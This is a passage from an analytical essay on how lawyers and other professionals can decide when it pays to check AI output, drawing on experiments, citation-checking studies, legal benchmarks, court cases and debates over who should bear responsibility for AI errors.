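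The scoring rewarded them for choosing carefully which sentences to send away. A right answer earned 12 points, minus an equal share for each sentence sent. In a four-sentence passage, sending one left 9 points and sending all four left none. They lost 6 points if they overlooked an error that made the program answer wrongly.

Suppose a participant suspects one of the four sentences and thinks the other three are fine. If q is the chance that the suspect sentence contains a serious error, accepting it earns on average

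12(1 − q) − 6q = 12 − 18q,

while sending it away earns 9. It pays to send it when q is more than one in six. To do well, participants therefore had to estimate where the system was likely to be wrong. Han and colleagues measured how far each participant's score fell short of the best possible one, and whether the shortfall shrank over 16 passages.

The gap to the best score did shrink for participants who spoke French fluently or moderately well. It grew for those with basic French, because they sent away more and more sentences to avoid the penalty. In effect, they learned that the system made errors but not where, so they trusted it too little. The same could happen to a lawyer who practises using a model on contracts from a field she hardly knows, because she would see that the model had been wrong but not what should have warned her.

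Participants soon learned to recognise incomplete or unnatural sentences and words that the system had misheard. They had the most trouble learning that the system did worse on sport than on science. Current language models seldom write unnatural sentences in English, so their users have to depend more on the kind of pattern that these participants found hard to learn.

On-screen aids didn't always help people learn. Participants who saw highlighting on the words that another program had marked as wrong got the most answers right, 70% compared with 65% for participants without any help. But they had the lowest average score, 39 points against 47, because they tended to send away whatever the program highlighted. Participants who saw a transcript of the French averaged 50 points and got 68% of the answers right. The transcript let them find the error for themselves, although it seemed to hold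 back those who were already fluent.

The study had only 45 participants, with 15 in each of these groups, so the smaller differences may be accidental. The participants may also have learned partly to expect errors in this task, since 11 of the 16 passages contained a serious one. Still, other experiments suggest that feedback helps. Workers in Bansal and colleagues' experiment recovered from a bad update when they saw the result of every decision. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who argued with consistently wrong assistants learned to resist them if they found out the right answers.

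### Facts, practice and checking routines

Training can teach people facts about models, give them practice with feedback, or drill them in a checking routine such as looking up every citation. Facts are the easiest to teach, but the experiments give little reason to expect general facts alone to change behaviour. People who had read that ChatGPT makes mistakes, or had seen a writing assistant make them, still accepted many errors.

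Facts about a particular product may be more useful, though none of these experiments tested them. If someone had told Jacquelene Robinson that her AI tool had no connection to Westlaw, she would have lost her main reason for trusting its citations. To remedy the mistaken inferences that Vafa and colleagues measured, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly proposes plain reports on how a model is likely to behave. Such reports could warn a lawyer that a model skilled at one task may not be skilled at another, but someone would have to rewrite them after every major update.

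The evidence for practice with feedback is better, and comes mostly from exercises in which people learned the result within minutes. Employers can give similarly quick feedback by using old files whose errors they already know. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a similar pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then did an exercise using a chatbot. It is unclear how long such learning lasts. Clerc and colleagues tested their pupils after two days, and Han and colleagues tested theirs during the exercise.

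There is less direct evidence for checking routines than for any other kind of teaching, although professional rules depend on them most. Bo and colleagues tested a reminder to verify the advice, but the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that nobody could look up. The case for routines is theoretical. A lawyer who looks up every witness and citation doesn't have to predict or notice errors, and the other kinds of teaching have struggled to improve those abilities.

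A routine can still fail if people stop following it. A lawyer who has looked up 300 citations without finding a false one may start to skip the check, and these experiments were too short to show how soon that happens. Researchers could find out by teaching a checking routine to some of a firm's lawyers, giving the others a lecture on hallucinations, and comparing the errors in both groups' filings six months later.

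## What a realistic standard of oversight would require

A checking routine can reduce the need to predict a model's errors. But nobody has time to check everything thoroughly, and a lawyer who has to choose what to check needs some idea of where the model makes mistakes.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the chance of an error, s the share of errors that a check catches, L the loss from a missed error and c the cost of checking. On average the check prevents a loss of p × s × L, so it pays when

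p × s × L > c.

Suppose a missed error costs $10,000 and the check catches 90% of errors. If looking up a citation takes $25 worth of a lawyer's time, it pays when p exceeds

25 / (0.9 × 10,000) ≈ 0.28%,

or one false citation in 360. In an earlier test of commercial legal research tools, between 17% and 33% of answers were wrong or unsupported, as Williams reports in *From Process to Evidence* (2026). Not every wrong answer contains a false citation, and the tools may have improved since. But even if only one citation in 100 were false, the check would prevent $90 of expected loss for $25. The lawyer can be badly wrong about the error rate and still make the right decision.

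Now suppose the only way to check a piece of work is to redo the analysis, at a cost of $2,000. With the same L and s, this pays only when p exceeds

2,000 / (0.9 × 10,000) ≈ 22%.

If the true chance of an error is 5%, she spends $2,000 to prevent an expected loss of $450. If it is 40%, she prevents an expected loss of $3,600. Either figure is believable for a difficult task, so here she needs a good estimate of p.

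She could try to learn from experience that a check isn't worth doing. A check finds errors at a rate of p × s, and it stops paying when that rate falls below c / L. By the same reasoning that required 300 clean answers to show an error rate below 1%, she would need about 3L / c checks that found nothing. At a cost of c each, they come to

(3L / c) × c = 3L,

or about $30,000, whichever check she has in mind. That is some 1,200 citation checks or 15 re-analyses of similar work. The money isn't wasted, because the checks would catch errors along the way, but few lawyers who practise alone will redo 15 analyses before the next model comes out. A firm with 100 lawyers could share the cost, and a developer with thousands of customers could spread it further.

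The result also depends on whose loss she counts. If she counted only a fine like the $2,500 one the court imposed on the lawyer in *Fletcher*, the $2,000 re-analysis would be worth its cost only when p exceeded 89%, and she would almost never do it. But Aarons's client, who was serving a life sentence, had the most to lose from his brief. L has to include the client's loss, and for some clients no dollar figure will be adequate.

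### What a check catches

The 90% in these examples is too high for some kinds of error. A database search catches nearly all invented cases, but it can't show whether a real case supports the lawyer's claim. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested whether language models can check this. Verma took real citations from court opinions and briefs and either substituted an unrelated case or changed only the page number. Fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. When they missed a wrong page, they had usually accepted it because it was on the right topic, much as the doctors who used CORA seem to have done with its sources.

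Checking software also raises false alarms, which add to c because someone has to investigate them. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages (61%) but flagged 35% of the correct citations. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 4% of the correct citations but caught 37% of the wrong pages. In another test, from Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), the software that caught the most errors (83%) flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones.

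Even searching for a case can be inconclusive. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 citations from real briefs and could not find 2,854 of them, about one in ten, in CourtListener, a free database. Most of these cited the commercial databases Westlaw and Lexis, so a lawyer without a subscription would have trouble telling them from invented ones.

Software can still be a useful first pass. Suppose it catches 60% of wrong citations, and a lawyer who then reads each cited page, at a cost of $25, brings the total to 90%. Her reading adds 30 percentage points, so it pays when p exceeds

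25 / (0.3 × 10,000) ≈ 0.83%.

That threshold is three times as high as without the software, but still low. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a rule of the same form for AI agents that pass work to one another: stricter checking is justified only if it catches enough extra errors to warrant the extra resources it uses.

Williams argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work, so for a missing precedent, the s of reading a memo carefully is close to zero. Checking every citation in the memo is cheaper, but a lawyer who has done so may still need to decide whether to pay for the $2,000 re-analysis.

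### When an agent delivers a day's work at once

An AI agent can now deliver the equivalent of a day's work at once, usually mixing items that are easy to check with judgements that are not. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, tests agents on more than 1,200 tasks modelled on law firms' work. In May 2026, the leading models completed fewer than 10% of these tasks without a fault (Baruo, 2026, *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB*).

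This sounds worse than it is. The test has about 75,000 grading criteria, or some 60 per task, and an agent must meet all of them to pass. If it met each one 96% of the time, independently, it would complete

0.96⁶⁰ ≈ 9%

of the tasks. So an agent can get nearly everything right and still almost never deliver a faultless day's work. Newer models have probably improved on the May results, but a long piece of work gives even a very good model many chances to slip.

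A lawyer who set p at 90% based on this test would redo everything. That would be a mistake, because most faults don't cost $10,000. She needs to know the chance of a serious error, and she can't get that from a pass mark that treats all faults alike. If she redoes everything, the agent saves her no time and serves only as a second opinion.

She can often do better by splitting the task. Suppose an agent has to compare 200 leases and advise on which to renew. She could have it stop after extracting the rent and renewal terms, and spend $200 checking a selection of them. If that catches 60% of the serious errors made so far, the check is worth its cost when p exceeds 200 / (0.6 × 10,000), or about 3.3%. She can estimate p much less precisely than she would need to for a full re-analysis, and she can catch early mistakes before they affect later work. She would still have to review the final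 advice. *Verification Allocation* models a check on the material an agent receives as removing the errors it would have inherited, but not those it then makes itself.

Williams lists five options for a lawyer when checking the tool's output takes a lot of work. She can decline the task, do it without the tool, use the tool only for the parts she can check, check everything anyway, or check what she can and accept the remaining risk. He thinks her duties permit all five, though some could leave her liable.

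### Whether checking cancels the gain

Joshua Yuvaraj, who teaches law at the University of Auckland, doubts that lawyers gain much from AI once they have checked its work properly. In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), he defines the value of AI as the time and money it saves minus the time and money spent verifying its output.

1. A language model reproduces patterns in its training data and has no grasp of whether a statement is true, so it makes mistakes.
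2. Users can't see how it reached an answer, so they can't judge the answer by its reasoning.
3. Lawyers have to stand by the accuracy of everything they produce.
4. They must therefore verify all of the model's output, and do so by hand, because automated checkers may have the same flaws.
5. As AI makes them more efficient, the need to verify grows correspondingly, so the net gain is often negligible.

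The premises about mistakes and hidden reasoning are broadly right, and so is the one about accuracy, at least for court filings. But they don't imply that lawyers must verify everything exhaustively. The ABA's Opinion 512 lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task, and a lawyer who uses a chatbot to brainstorm questions for a witness has little to verify.

The last step is the weakest, because it is a claim about time. In a shorter article, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls this claim a hypothesis. His reason is that mistakes harm clients more as lawyers trust AI more, which makes verification more important. But a check doesn't necessarily take longer because it matters more, since looking up a case takes as long in a murder appeal as in a parking dispute.

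*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, objects that Yuvaraj has no data showing that cases found with AI take longer to verify than cases found in other ways. It adds that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, and that editing a reasonable draft is faster than starting from a blank page. This is plausible, but the critique gives no timings either. A reader commented that a made-up case can take a long time to rule out, a problem that textbooks and citation indexes don't create. CourtListener lacks one citation in ten, which suggests that the reader's concern is valid.

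The best reply to Yuvaraj is that checking sometimes takes much less time than producing. It may take an afternoon to find a case that supports an unusual argument, but only ten minutes to read the relevant page and confirm that it does. Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* supports Yuvaraj with an example in which AI does ten hours of research and returns 25 citations. Confirming that each case exists and supports the point could take the lawyer eight hours or more. That is about 19 minutes per citation, which is reasonable if she reads the cases properly. But the original ten hours would presumably have included reading the cases she decided to cite, so the hours spent checking are a part of the original job that AI can't do for her, not extra work. If they take only eight hours, she still saves two.

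Yuvaraj's conclusion is much stronger for work that a lawyer can check only by redoing it, such as a search for every relevant precedent or an assessment of whether to settle. The cost of checking that work, c, is close to the cost of doing it without AI. The gain from AI should be largest where an answer is hard to find but easy to confirm.

### How trained researchers check in practice

The checking rule depends on people knowing how much time and effort a check takes, and then doing it. Academic researchers should be good at this because they are trained to verify sources. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 of them, all doctoral students or postdocs, use language models for work they had already planned, such as finding or summarising papers. The participants thought aloud for half an hour and then answered questions. Nobody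 told them beforehand that the study was about verification.

Nine of the 16 participants said they didn't trust language models. Even so, six put off checking until they needed the information for a paper, thesis or other research output. Six noticed inaccuracies and accepted them without checking further. Some of this was sensible. One participant saw that the model wrote "GPT-4" where the paper used GPT-4v, and let it pass because it made no difference to her purpose. Postponing a check also saves time if the information never gets used. But Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the occasion for a postponed check may never arise, and people may forget which of their beliefs they meant to verify.

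One participant, who had received inaccurate quotations before, looked up a quotation and found its two halves in separate sentences of the source. The participant counted this as a success and didn't check the next two quotations. A court might well regard two sentences spliced together as a misquotation.

When the participants did check, they often had trouble. Some searched a paper for a phrase from the model's summary and found nothing, because the model had reworded it. Links led to missing or unrelated pages. One participant asked three times for sources and got invented references in perfect academic format. Another discarded a paper because a tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review.

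Participants found it harder to check whether a paper was relevant than whether it existed. The models often began by restating the question, which made the rest of the answer seem to address it. They also listed papers with suitable titles that did not support the point, which participants discovered only by opening the papers. Some participants first reread their own questions, assuming they had asked for the wrong thing.

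People who knew little about a topic often didn't check at all, although they had the most reason to. Experts noticed small discrepancies that made them suspicious, but one participant accepted unfamiliar information if it sounded plausible. A rule that relies on users to check when they are suspicious will therefore work worst for people who know little about the topic.

The study is small, and most participants used ChatGPT with GPT-4o, which is now outdated. It also didn't measure how many errors participants missed, and they may not have mentioned quick decisions not to check. Still, it suggests that people who estimate c and s without observing users at work will tend to put c too low and s too high.

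### Dividing the work between user, employer and provider

Williams examined the rules, reports and guidelines on AI in the New York courts and found that they repeatedly require evidence that doesn't exist. He notes that where a judge has adopted the model rule in Part 161, people who use AI must understand each tool's "capabilities and limitations" and review what they file. To do this well, they need to know how often a tool fails, how serious its failures are and how likely someone is to catch them (roughly p, L and s). Hardly anyone has measured these for legal work, and the State Bar Association acknowledges that independent studies and benchmarks are unavailable. The bar's report on access to justice nevertheless advises legal aid organisations, which have little money or technical staff, to track their own error rates. Williams calls this a misallocation because it leaves evaluation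 to those least able to do it.

An individual professional can reasonably be expected to know what the product she uses does, including whether it searches a database, which one, and whether she has to start the citation checker herself. These questions have definite answers, and she can ask them without a theory of language models. Jacquelene Robinson's mistake about Westlaw was of this kind. The professional can also judge the stakes, since she knows the client and the case. She should do the quick checks on everything she relies on, and reserve the slower ones for work where a mistake would do serious harm or where somebody has given her reason to think the tool is weak. She can't produce reliable error rates, and requiring her to would mostly produce guesses.

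Her employer can estimate p more easily, because it can spread the cost of testing over many users. Some large law firms already test models on their own questions. Linklaters, a London firm, wrote 50 difficult questions covering ten areas of practice. Its senior lawyers mark each answer out of ten, with five marks for substance, three for citations and two for clarity. In 2023 the best model scored 4.4, according to Irish Legal News' *Linklaters tests AI with legal exams to assess reliability*. A later round, Linklaters' *The LinksAI English law benchmark (Version 2)*, found OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 significantly more accurate, with fewer false citations. According to the Law Gazette, the firm concluded that models could help with a first draft or a cross-check, but that nobody should use them for advice on English law without expert supervision. In Australia, Allens (2025) had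 23 senior lawyers mark seven models' answers to 30 questions.

These tests help a firm decide which tasks to allow, but 30 or 50 questions can't establish a low error rate, and expert marking is slow when developers release new models every few weeks. A firm could also keep a set of old files whose answers it knows, test the model on them whenever the vendor changes it, and keep staff on the old version until it has the results. It could also log the errors its staff find, by task and version. The tests measure models, so they don't show whether clients receive better advice. To find that out, a firm would have to count the errors in finished work before and after it began testing.

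The New York courts control which tools their judges and staff may use. Their policy treats general-purpose AI as unsuitable for legal research and writing, so employees don't have to work out its error rate on those tasks. But Williams points out that official approval means only that a tool is safe to use, not that it is good at any particular job.

Employers also decide whether anyone has time to check. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in Mississippi, a law firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of its lawyers still filed hallucinated material. Williams observes that the policy didn't specify how much verification the tool and the task required. In interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), several public defenders described using AI for a first pass through recorded evidence and then watching the recordings themselves.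 One expected that people short of time would be tempted to accept the output without checking it. An employer who buys a tool to cut ten hours of research to two, and bills or staffs on that basis, leaves no time for the eight hours of reading in Above the Law's example.

Providers know when a model changes, and they can test it on a scale no customer can match. Williams wants error rates for each task, along with the test conditions, such as the length and format of the documents, the jurisdiction and the tool's version. A single figure for the whole product would be of little use to a lawyer who summarises 500-page scanned records. Providers should also announce changes and say which tasks have got worse, for example by publishing the compatibility of each update. Because providers benefit from good results, someone independent should be able to repeat the tests.

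For over a decade, courts have accepted software that sorts documents by relevance before a trial, because researchers and lawyers together developed ways to measure how many of the relevant documents it finds. They could measure this because the set of documents is fixed and people can label a sample at a reasonable cost. A firm that uses a language model to summarize leases can also check a random sample and estimate how often the summaries contain a serious error, even though each summary is unique. Williams thinks these statistical methods don't carry over to generated text because each document is unique, which seems too pessimistic for routine work. He is right that measuring errors is much harder for legal arguments, where experts may disagree about what counts as correct.

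Lawyers who practise alone and people who represent themselves have no employer to do this. A bar association or a network of legal aid offices could run shared tests for them. The tests would cost about $30,000 for each kind of task, by the earlier calculation, which is expensive for one lawyer but cheap for an association with thousands of members.

### Whether oversight rules excuse bad systems

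*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for people to oversee algorithms in government, and found two flaws. First, research suggests that people can't do the overseeing these policies expect of them. Second, the policies create the impression that someone is catching the errors, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty systems and then blame the staff who operate them.

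One of Green's examples is the Detroit police, who arrested a man solely because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the companies that supplied the technology also blamed its users. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green doesn't excuse the officers, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

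He doesn't think training can solve this. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff who then have to catch its mistakes. In the CORA experiment, for example, the doctors would have got more answers right by always following the system than they did by using their judgement.

This is a serious objection to any competence duty that applies only to individuals. If courts and licensing boards enforce only the user's part of the division proposed here, employers and providers can neglect theirs and blame the professional who signed the work. Even if employers had a duty, they could reduce it to a written policy requiring staff to verify everything, like the one in *Withers*.

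Defenders of professional duties can reply that professionals have always answered for things they can't fully predict. A senior lawyer who signs a brief can't foresee every mistake her junior will make, and a doctor can't tell which blood test will be wrong. Both accept responsibility anyway, and their clients and patients are better off for it.

The comparison is fair up to a point. The senior lawyer chose the junior, has watched her work, and can ask how she reached a conclusion. The senior lawyer can also judge roughly what a junior will find difficult, because she once found it difficult herself, but judging a language model the same way may mislead her. The junior also doesn't change overnight, as a model can. The doctor's case supports the division of work. She can rely on a blood test without understanding the chemistry because the laboratory and the manufacturer have measured how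 often it fails. If they hadn't, we would not expect her to make up for the missing measurements by being vigilant.

Much of Green's evidence also concerns predictions that nobody can look up, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. But a lawyer can look up a citation, so it is reasonable to hold her responsible for errors that a quick check would have caught, regardless of the tool's quality. The court in *Withers* ordered the lawyer to attend courses on AI tools, but a habit of looking up citations would have been enough to catch an invented case.

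For errors that only an expensive check would reveal, Green's alternative is more convincing than a duty to be careful. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he would require it to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it in the way the agency plans. The public would then review this justification. The demand for evidence also makes sense for a law firm choosing software, though public approval makes little sense there. A firm that relies on its lawyers' review could measure s by planting errors in old files. If the lawyers caught 40% of them, s would be 0.4, and the $2,000 re-analysis would be worth paying for only when p exceeded 50%. The firm would then have good reason to find a better check or not use the tool for that task.

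How much blame a user deserves depends on what she could have done. A lawyer who practises alone and chooses her own tool has more control over it than an associate who must use whatever the firm has bought. Suppose the associate checks every citation in an AI-written memo, but an unannounced update has made the tool more likely to leave out unfavourable precedents, and the memo omits one that decides the case. To find it, she would have had to repeat the research that the firm bought the tool to avoid. If a disciplinary board punished only her, neither the firm nor the provider would have a reason to change anything.
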